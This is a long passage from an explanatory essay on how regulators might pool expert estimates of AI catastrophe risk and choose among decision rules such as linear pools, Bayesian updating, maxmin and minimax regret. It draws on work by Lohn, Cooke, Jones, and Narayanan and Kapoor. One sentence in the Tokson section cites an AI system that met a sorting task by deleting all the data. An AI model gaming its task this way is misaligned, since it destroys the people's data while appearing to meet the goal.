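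Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule assumes that the experts bring independent evidence, and, as Lohn notes, ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%. Any estimate below 50% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, and two such estimates are stronger evidence than one.

But 50% is a strange starting point for an event that has never happened. If both experts had started from 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, each estimate would be strong evidence for catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would then give about 81%, compared with 4% when both experts start from 50%.

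Experts on AI mostly draw on the same published research, so their evidence is far from independent. For experts who have read the same articles but reached different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a method related to the geometric mean of odds that also accounts for ignorance. In the version with 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between the two experts' own values of 0.045 and 0.06.

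Lohn expects that high Plausibility numbers may prompt stronger action on AI, but a regulator could misread them. A Plausibility of 1 means only that nobody has evidence against a catastrophe, and a regulator who multiplied the loss by 1 would be treating that lack of evidence as certainty that the catastrophe will happen. If the experts were equally ignorant about whether AI would prevent some other catastrophe, the Plausibility that it would do so would also be 1. High Plausibility is a good reason to demand evidence of safety, as under the burden-of-proof version, but it doesn't measure how likely the harm is.

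### Better judges and borrowed opinions

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are better judges than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, which he called the classical model. Analysts first ask the experts test questions from their own field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. The experts reply with ranges, such as one that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Analysts then score them on two things:

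- Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside the ranges as often as it should. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only three times in ten is badly overconfident.
- Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could always be right by giving enormous ones.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analysts then use these weights in a linear pool.

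Weights can matter more than the choice of formula. On the same Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. But there are no past AI catastrophes to use as test questions. Analysts could ask about next year's AI systems instead, but an expert who predicts those well may still be a poor judge of whether AI systems will one day escape control.

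Even a sharp cut in weight may not remove a pessimist's influence. Suppose the regulator used test scores to set the weights, and gave 60% to the expert who said 0.1%, 30% to the one who said 1% and only 10% to the one who said 50%. The linear pool would be 5.4%, and the pessimist's estimate would account for 93% of it.

Experts also borrow opinions from one another. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) recalls an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. The average may look precise even if nobody knows anything about the emperor. Similarly, a hundred researchers who all got their estimate from the same book provide little more evidence than the book does.

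Suppose the regulator adds two experts to her panel of three, and both say 50% because the first pessimist persuaded them. The linear pool rises from 17% to 30%, the geometric mean of odds from 2.1% to 9.1%, and the median from 1% to 50%. The median is the safest of the three formulas against one extreme expert, but not against an extreme group whose members share a source. If the two new experts had copied the optimist instead, the median would have fallen to 0.1%. The regulator therefore needs to know where each expert's view came from before she counts it as a separate opinion.

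### The earthquake studies

American nuclear regulators ran into these problems in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute had each used expert judgement to estimate how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. According to the National Research Council, the two studies ranked the plants in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer together. The council attributed the gap between the averages partly to the use of an ordinary average, which gives most weight to the largest numbers when the numbers span several orders of magnitude.

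The official explanation for the gap between the two studies is that they differed in both the experts' inputs and the procedures for handling them. It comes from *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), a committee formed because the studies disagreed. People sometimes blame the gap on one outlying expert who drove up Livermore's average. The committee's sponsors did warn that strict equal weighting can leave the final estimate "driven by a single outlier input", but they meant this as a general danger. Further work at Livermore traced the gap to how the two teams had obtained their experts' estimates. The National Research Council reports that the difference shrank to small factors once researchers allowed for that.

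So the averaging magnified a disagreement that came largely from how people asked the questions. The same could happen in AI surveys, where changing the answer format can also shift estimates enormously.

Budnitz and colleagues recommended a process instead of a better formula. Experts first assess the whole range of defensible views, rather than just defending their own, and then advise a facilitator on how to represent what the informed scientific community thinks. The committee hoped that equal weights would usually be fair after this process. If equal weights plainly misrepresented the community, the facilitator could use unequal ones, and the sponsors expected this to reduce the weight of an expert who persisted in an outlying view.

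That is the opposite of giving extra weight to the most worried expert. It works well if the aim is to describe what a field thinks, but a true warning may come from someone the field does not yet agree with. AI pessimists are also less isolated than the sponsors' outlier. One in twenty researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 70% or more, so a facilitator who gave them almost no weight would misrepresent the field.

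An outlier can also be an optimist who has made a mistake. In *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, Krinitzsky describes asking specialists how hard a large earthquake would shake a site 150 kilometres from its source. Their answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.5 times the acceleration of gravity. The site was a real dam in Mississippi, in an area that the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 had shaken severely, yet three specialists gave values so low that people there would barely have felt the shaking. They had used figures for the western United States, without realising that shaking fades with distance at a very different rate in the east. Giving those three less weight would have reduced the effect of the error, but Krinitzsky found it by checking how they had reached their numbers.

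## How unequal losses lower the threshold for caution

Even after settling on a way to average the experts' estimates, the regulator still has to decide how high a probability of catastrophe is too high. That depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose a new AI system brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, while holding it back brings neither. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. This is above zero only when

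p < B/(B + L).

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. If the catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as the benefit would be good, L = 19B and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A regulator who puts the risk at 6% should then hold back the system, even though she thinks it is 94% likely to be safe.

For the three experts who said 0.1%, 1% and 50%, the choice of average now decides what she does:

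| Average | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of going ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | +0.80B | Go ahead |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | +0.58B | Go ahead |
| Linear pool | 17% | −2.4B | Hold back |

The table would look different with other stakes. Under the linear pool, she should hold back if the loss is more than about five times the benefit. The loss has to be more than 46 times the benefit under the geometric mean of odds, and more than 99 times under the median. Above 99 times, she should hold back whichever average she uses. The limit of one in 10 million that Price took from aviation would be the right threshold if the loss were about 10 million times the benefit.

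Setting the value of holding back at zero is partly a convention, since B can include everything people would go without. But it also assumes that holding back removes the danger, which is false if another company builds the same system.

### Choices of degree

Many precautions involve choosing an amount. The regulator may have to decide how many weeks of safety testing to require without knowing how many it would take to find a dangerous fault. Suppose each week too few does nine times as much harm as each week too many. She should then keep adding weeks as long as the chance that the next one is needed is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm from leaving it out equals the expected harm from adding it. She should therefore require the number of weeks that she thinks has a 90% chance of being enough, which is the 90th percentile of her distribution.

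In general, if each unit of shortfall causes a loss of s and each unit of excess causes a loss of e, the best amount has a probability s/(s + e) of being enough. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

Say an unnecessary week is a loss of 1 and a missing week is a loss of 9, and the regulator thinks the time needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 weeks. Her average estimate is 20 weeks, but she should require 36, because that reduces the expected loss from 50 to 18.

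In both kinds of choice, the stakes change what the regulator does, not what she believes. After requiring 36 weeks, she should still say that her average estimate is 20, and after refusing a permit at 6%, she should still say that the system is probably safe. This is the simplest form of the decision version of the argument, and it gives a pessimist's estimate no extra weight for being high. The pessimist affects the 90th percentile only to the extent that the regulator already thinks the pessimist may be right.

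### Whether stakes belong in scientific judgement

Some philosophers doubt that the scientists who advise the regulator can keep stakes and beliefs apart in this way. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

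Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine in which tests have found no live virus. The tests might justify enough confidence to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of the two uses. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist instead reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide based on their own stakes.

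Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. One was that it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

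Heather Douglas, from whom Price borrowed the contrast between emergency rooms and courts, found a more practical problem. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she points out that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion, and that the people who use the conclusion never see most of those choices. Her examples come from studies in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to see whether it causes cancer. The researchers had to choose how strict a test of statistical significance to use. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a larger or better study can reduce both errors. They also had to judge by eye whether changes in the rats' livers were cancerous, and toxicologists who looked at the same slides disagreed.

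Douglas, *Values in Science*, proposes that the stakes may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient but may not count as evidence. A toxicologist can reasonably require less proof before calling a slide cancerous because missing a carcinogen would be worse than a false alarm, but wanting dioxin banned is not a reason to call the slide cancerous. Critics object that nobody can tell which way a scientist is using the stakes. Douglas suggests watching how the scientist responds to new evidence. Someone whose judgment never changes as the uncertainty shrinks either has very lopsided values or is treating them as evidence, and advisers should be wary of relying on that person in either case.

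Philosophers still disagree about whether social and ethical values should influence what scientists tell the public. Stephen John, discussing research on neonicotinoid insecticides, argues that they should not, and that Rudner's kind of reasoning doesn't apply to public communication. Others have hoped that scientists could avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainty, as the UN's climate panel does, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel has not avoided them.

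For AI, Jeffrey's division of labour works well at the last step, because surveys already ask experts for probabilities and the regulator can supply B and L herself. Douglas's problem arises earlier, in the evidence. A tester who finds an AI system giving a false answer has to record it as deception or as a mistake. If she records doubtful cases as deception as a precaution, an expert who relies on her records will give a higher probability without knowing that it already includes a margin for caution.

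### Double counting

Margins like the tester's can combine into a larger margin than anyone intended. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how this happened at American agencies regulating cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on each risk, so its staff tended to choose the more alarming assumption at every step. They might assume that factories ran at full capacity, that people spent their lives outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans reacted like the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. Each choice looked prudent, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high.

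The same can happen with AI. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and three experts honestly believe that the risk is 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. Their linear pool is 1.2%, so the regulator should go ahead. Now add three precautions:

1. Each expert doubles their estimate to be safe, which raises the pool to 2.4%.
2. The regulator counts the most worried expert twice, which raises it to 3.3%.
3. Her office's rules tell her to double the result as a safety margin, which raises it to 6.6%.

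She holds the system back and gives up an expected gain of 0.76B. The 5% threshold already allowed for a catastrophe 19 times as bad as the benefit is good. The three precautions together multiply the risk by 5.5, so she is in effect applying a threshold of about 0.9% to the experts' honest estimates. That threshold would be right if the catastrophe were 109 times as bad as the benefit is good, but nobody decided that it was. If she thinks 109 is the correct figure, she can openly use it to set the threshold, so that others can challenge it.

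Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend the same separation. Scientists should report how likely each estimate is to be correct, and officials should average the estimates, weighted by those likelihoods. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it gives cancer to 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which is almost twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the worst-case one. Officials who follow this advice take account of the pessimistic estimate without treating it as true.

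Exaggerating risks can also make people less safe. Suppose one pesticide certainly causes cancer in 1 of every 10,000 people exposed each year. Another has a 5% chance of causing it in 1 of every 1,000 and is otherwise harmless, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. An agency that compares worst cases would choose the first pesticide and double the expected number of cancers. Some people would defend this choice because they think many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt this, but add that even if it were true, it would be no reason to inflate the probability. In the threshold, any extra weight given to mass death belongs in L.

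People disagree about how much regulators overstate risks. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rejected the charge that risk experts are overcautious. Some upward corrections are also not double counting. Choosing the linear pool because the experts hold rival models makes the estimate more accurate, but choosing it for its high number adds a hidden margin. If there were good evidence that AI companies press their staff to sound less worried, raising those employees' estimates would also be a correction.

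### Pascal's mugging

As L grows, the threshold falls toward zero, which makes this rule vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger tells the regulator that he will kill a trillion people by magic unless she hands over her purse. She is almost certain that he can't, but however small a probability she gives his threat, he can claim enough victims to make paying look worthwhile. The problem is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as a believer.

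Acting on a small probability can be reasonable. Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Socrates' defence of inquiry, and calculates that if knowledge is valuable enough compared with the effort of looking for it, the search can be rational even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. He adds that "faith" in such cases means committing to a course of action, not believing that the unlikely thing is true.

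Price replies that estimates of AI disaster are far from tiny, which answers the objection for most published figures. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the regulator should hold back whenever the loss is larger than the benefit. At 0.1%, the loss has to be 999 times the benefit, and the death of everyone alive could easily outweigh the usefulness of one AI system by that much. Neither calculation relies on imagined losses in the trillions. But the reply works only if the estimates are roughly right. Changing the answer format once lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million, and if the true risk were that small, the objection would apply again. Price grants that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

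The loss L can also become very large if it includes everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley argue that counting all these people would justify reducing extinction risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, a policy democratic governments can't adopt. They think governments don't need this argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

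### Jones's models of growth and risk

The regulator's figure of L = 19B was only an example. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones shows what the ratio might be under standard economic assumptions. In his main model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that either kills everyone immediately or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If welfare is U₀ without the AI and U₁ if the AI turns out to be safe, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the same threshold as before, with L = U₀ and B = U₁ − U₀. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption, and that 1% of people die each year without AI.

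The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
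|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, the threshold is almost exactly the regulator's 5%. Even infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%, because people are already so close to the ceiling that more wealth adds little. Longer lives raise it far more, because years of life gained are directly comparable with years lost in a catastrophe. If AI also halved the death rate, the regulator could accept the linear pool's 17%. Whether she should go ahead may therefore depend as much on how much AI improves medicine as on which expert is right.

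A simpler version of the model shows that a small change in the assumed risk can reverse such results. With γ at 1 and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of AI-driven growth, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times today's consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never run the AI. Jones says he made up both percentages.

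He also gives two reasons for more caution than his figures imply. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds the option to pause and allows for growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

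A second model deals with a choice of degree. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In the main case:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years.
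- Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the AI risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. If the calculation also includes one future generation of the same size as the present one, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

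At the optimist's estimate of 0.1% risk, the best amount to spend is zero, because the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of life. By Jones's approximation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.3%. Even the regulator's median of 1% is well above that, so she would spend heavily whichever average she used, although the averages lead to different decisions about whether to let the system go ahead.

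Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety spending would remove. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations that varied this and the other assumptions, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Each simulation's best amount is for someone who knows that its assumptions are true. Someone who doesn't know which assumptions are true would have to choose the amount with the best expected result across all the simulations, which could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

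## Decision rules for when no probability can be trusted

The regulator needs a probability of catastrophe to compare a risk with the threshold. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a good enough estimate. They don't object to forecasting as research, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a bare number doesn't provide one. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting.

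Insurers justify their estimate of a driver's accident risk with the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

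A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers know from thousands of small impacts how much rarer larger ones are, and they can calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rely on much less well-supported assumptions and don't address loss of control.

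Forecasters are then left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, their written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

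Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record, however good, could justify trusting their unexplained estimates of very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster is better.

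That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still couldn't tell whether the habit affected someone's estimate of human extinction.

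Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who want restrictions should have to justify their estimates, because otherwise a government could limit freedom based on a guess. Price wants to avoid missing a catastrophe, so he puts the burden on people who dismiss the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. The reader also pointed out that the essay's claim that restricting development would probably increase the risk is itself an uncertain forecast.

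### Does ignorance favour caution?

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to the essay in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that regulators have never waited for exact numbers, and that they acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. He grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He thinks officials can reasonably follow a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. For AI, he would start with basic safety requirements for developers, like those in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

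Tokson also denies that the experts' numbers are baseless. A forecaster can break the path to extinction into steps, find partial precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities. For example, one AI system was assigned to sort data quickly and found that the fastest way was to delete all of it, and invasive species have often driven native ones extinct. These precedents make each step easier to imagine, but they hardly settle whether its probability is 5% or 50%. Tokson also overstates how much experts agree when he writes that a majority of them give extinction or something equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, this was true for only one of the three versions of the question, where the figure was 51%.

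His general point holds up better, because people do sometimes put numbers on disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which American insurers must estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, hour and wind direction all specified. Carpenter and colleagues would like something similar for AI, with one team inventing detailed catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimating their probability and cost. But they think AI is a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities.

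Some people take this ignorance as a reason to go ahead. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, so every specific future, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He suspects that people who keep arguing about AI risk talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. Cowen supports AI safety research but concludes that "we should take the plunge".

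The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title consists of arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument:

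- Inventions have never killed everyone, so perhaps the risk is close to zero. But on several occasions a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which by the same method suggests a risk close to 100%.
- Extinction may be only one of a hundred possible futures. But the hundred are not equally likely, and anyone can make the list longer by inventing more of them.
- Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people when nobody had yet studied the question.

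These replies work against the claim that ignorance makes a catastrophe unlikely. But Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% each to extinction, a permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither, which adds up to 150%. His own estimate of 33% comes from thinking about the question, not from this rule.

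Cowen has a better argument that Alexander doesn't address. When people ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long period of stability most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so refusing AI would bring its own radical uncertainty and perhaps no benefits. This argument depends on holding back being risky too, not on catastrophe being unlikely.

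When the regulator has several probabilities and no good way to pick among them, she still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Decision theorists have proposed a number of such rules.

### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. People often don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer urn A for either. No single probability can explain this, because preferring urn A for red suggests that fewer than half the balls in urn B are red, while preferring it for black suggests that fewer than half are black. This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

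Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a person who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a whole set of them, and values each option by the least favourable:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C.

Here f is the option, u measures how good each outcome is, E_P is the expected value under probability P, and C is the set of credible probabilities. If C includes every possible mixture of balls in urn B, a bet on red from that urn is worth $0 in the worst case, while the same bet on urn A is worth $50.

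They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is that a person who likes two options equally must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

The regulator can apply this maxmin rule by treating her three experts' estimates as the credible set. With the same stakes as before (a benefit of 1, a loss of 19, and 0 for holding back), the expected value of going ahead is 0.98 on the 0.1% estimate, 0.80 on the 1% estimate, and −9 on the 50% estimate. She compares −9 with 0 and holds back. She can follow the rule without believing the pessimist, so it belongs to the decision version of the argument.

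A later derivation, in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), gives a reason for using the worst estimate instead of the average. The paper calls a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. On its account, she can convince others only if every credible probability supports the choice. This unanimity rule leaves many options unranked. The regulator has two experts who favour going ahead and one who doesn't, so she cannot convince others that either decision is right, but she still has to make one.

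Gilboa and colleagues fill the gap with two conditions. Under "consistency", the decision-maker must follow any ranking on which all the credible probabilities agree. Under "caution", she must choose an option with a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless every credible probability supports the uncertain one. Together with some standard technical conditions, these lead to exactly the maxmin rule, with the same set of probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) applies this to panels of experts, such as epidemiologists advising a prime minister early in the Covid-19 pandemic. If the experts all prefer one policy, the government adopts it. Otherwise, it values each policy by the estimate of the expert most pessimistic about it, and picks the policy with the highest value.

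Almost all the pessimism in this derivation comes from the caution condition. Gilboa and colleagues describe it as much more demanding than consistency and acknowledge a common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable. A regulator who used the linear pool would also follow every unanimous ranking, so she could accept consistency and reject caution.

The caution condition also favours holding back only if the outcome of holding back is certain. Suppose one credible expert thought that holding back would leave the world exposed to other dangers, with an expected value of −10. The maxmin rule would then tell the regulator to go ahead, because the worst expected value of going ahead is −9. Cowen's claim that stability is not an option therefore matters a great deal, because if he is right, either choice could have the worst case.

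### Less extreme rules

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which M-Phi's *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes as a rule for evidence too sparse to support probabilities. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α, then adds the weighted values. Using the experts' expected values, going ahead is worth −9α + 0.98(1 − α). This is above zero only if α is below about 9.8%, so the regulator would have to be very optimistic to go ahead.

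Under this rule, only the best and worst cases affect the decision. If a hundred more experts agreed with the one who said 1%, the regulator's decision would stay the same. Gaspars-Wieloch warns that in some cases the rule gives "quite illogical and unexpected results", and proposes combining it with the older approach of treating all possibilities as equally likely.

Smooth ambiguity aversion takes every expert into account. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, imagine a manager who asks several experts about a venture and receives a different probability from each. She has some idea of how far to trust each expert. But a 20% guess that a particular expert is the best informed feels shakier to her than a 20% chance in a lottery, so she wants to be more careful with it. The model captures this with the formula

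V(f) = Σ μᵢ φ(EVᵢ),

where μᵢ is her trust in expert i, EVᵢ is the expected value of the option according to that expert, and φ is a curve that bends downward, so that bad expected values count for more than good ones.

Suppose the regulator trusts the three experts equally and uses φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x). Going ahead then gives φ-values of −0.91, −0.92 and −2.46, which average −1.43. Going ahead is therefore as bad as a certain loss of 3.6, which has the same φ-value. Under the linear pool, it was as bad as a certain loss of 2.4.

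The formula also gives an exact meaning to "extra weight for pessimists". When the regulator considers a small change to the plan, each expert's effective weight is proportional to μᵢ times the slope of φ at that expert's expected value. The pessimist's effective weight is 2.46/(0.91 + 0.92 + 2.46), or about 57%. When the regulator evaluates an additional safety feature, she should therefore give the pessimist's opinion of it 57% of the weight instead of 33%, even though she doesn't think the pessimist is more likely to be right than the others.

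In this case she would have held back anyway, but ambiguity aversion can change the decision. Suppose she gives the pessimist a 7% chance of being right and splits the rest equally between the other two. Her linear pool is then 4.0%, below the 5% threshold, and going ahead has an expected value of +0.20. Under the smooth rule, however, going ahead is as bad as a certain loss of 0.23, so she holds back. With this curve, ambiguity aversion changes her decision whenever she gives the pessimist between about a 5.5% and a 9% chance of being right.

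The figure of 0.1 in the curve is arbitrary, and its effect depends on the size of the stakes. If the benefit and the loss were both ten times as large, the same curve would raise the pessimist's effective weight from 57% to 99.99%. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the maxmin rule is the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. They see an advantage in keeping the regulator's beliefs separate from her attitude to ambiguity. Under the maxmin rule, nobody could tell whether a larger credible set meant that she knew less or was more cautious. Under the smooth rule, she has to state her trust in each expert and her aversion to ambiguity separately, so critics can challenge either one.

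The decision-maker still needs a reason to trust the experts. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) study a version of the model in which she believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That version would suit a bank that is unsure how often borrowers default, but it doesn't suit human extinction, because no regulator would survive to use the data.

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, gives more weight to missed benefits. For each option and each expert, the regulator works out her regret, meaning how much worse that option would be than the best one if that expert were right. She then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Holding back has a largest regret of 0.98, which occurs if the optimist is right. Going ahead has a largest regret of 9, which occurs if the pessimist is right, so she holds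 back again.

| Rule | Going ahead | Holding back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −9 | 0 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz, 5% weight on the worst case | +0.48 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Hurwicz, 25% weight on the worst case | −1.5 | 0 | Hold back |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, equal trust | −3.6 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 9 | 0.98 | Hold back |

The rules in the table agree partly because the pessimist's estimate is so high. If it were 6% instead of 50%, the pessimist's expected value for going ahead would be −0.2. The regulator would still hold back under maxmin, because −0.2 is below zero. Under minimax regret she would go ahead, because her maximum regret would be 0.2 if she went ahead and 0.98 if she held back. With these payoffs, a pessimist can block the system with an estimate above 5% under maxmin, but only with one above 9.9% under minimax regret.

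A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the decision. In the case where the pessimist says 6%, suppose the regulator could also choose an emergency defence programme worth 1.5 if the pessimist is right and −5 if either of the other experts is. The programme's largest possible regret is 5.98, so she rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret from going ahead to 1.7 and the largest regret from holding back to 1.5, so she now holds back instead of going ahead.

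### Objections to judging by the worst case

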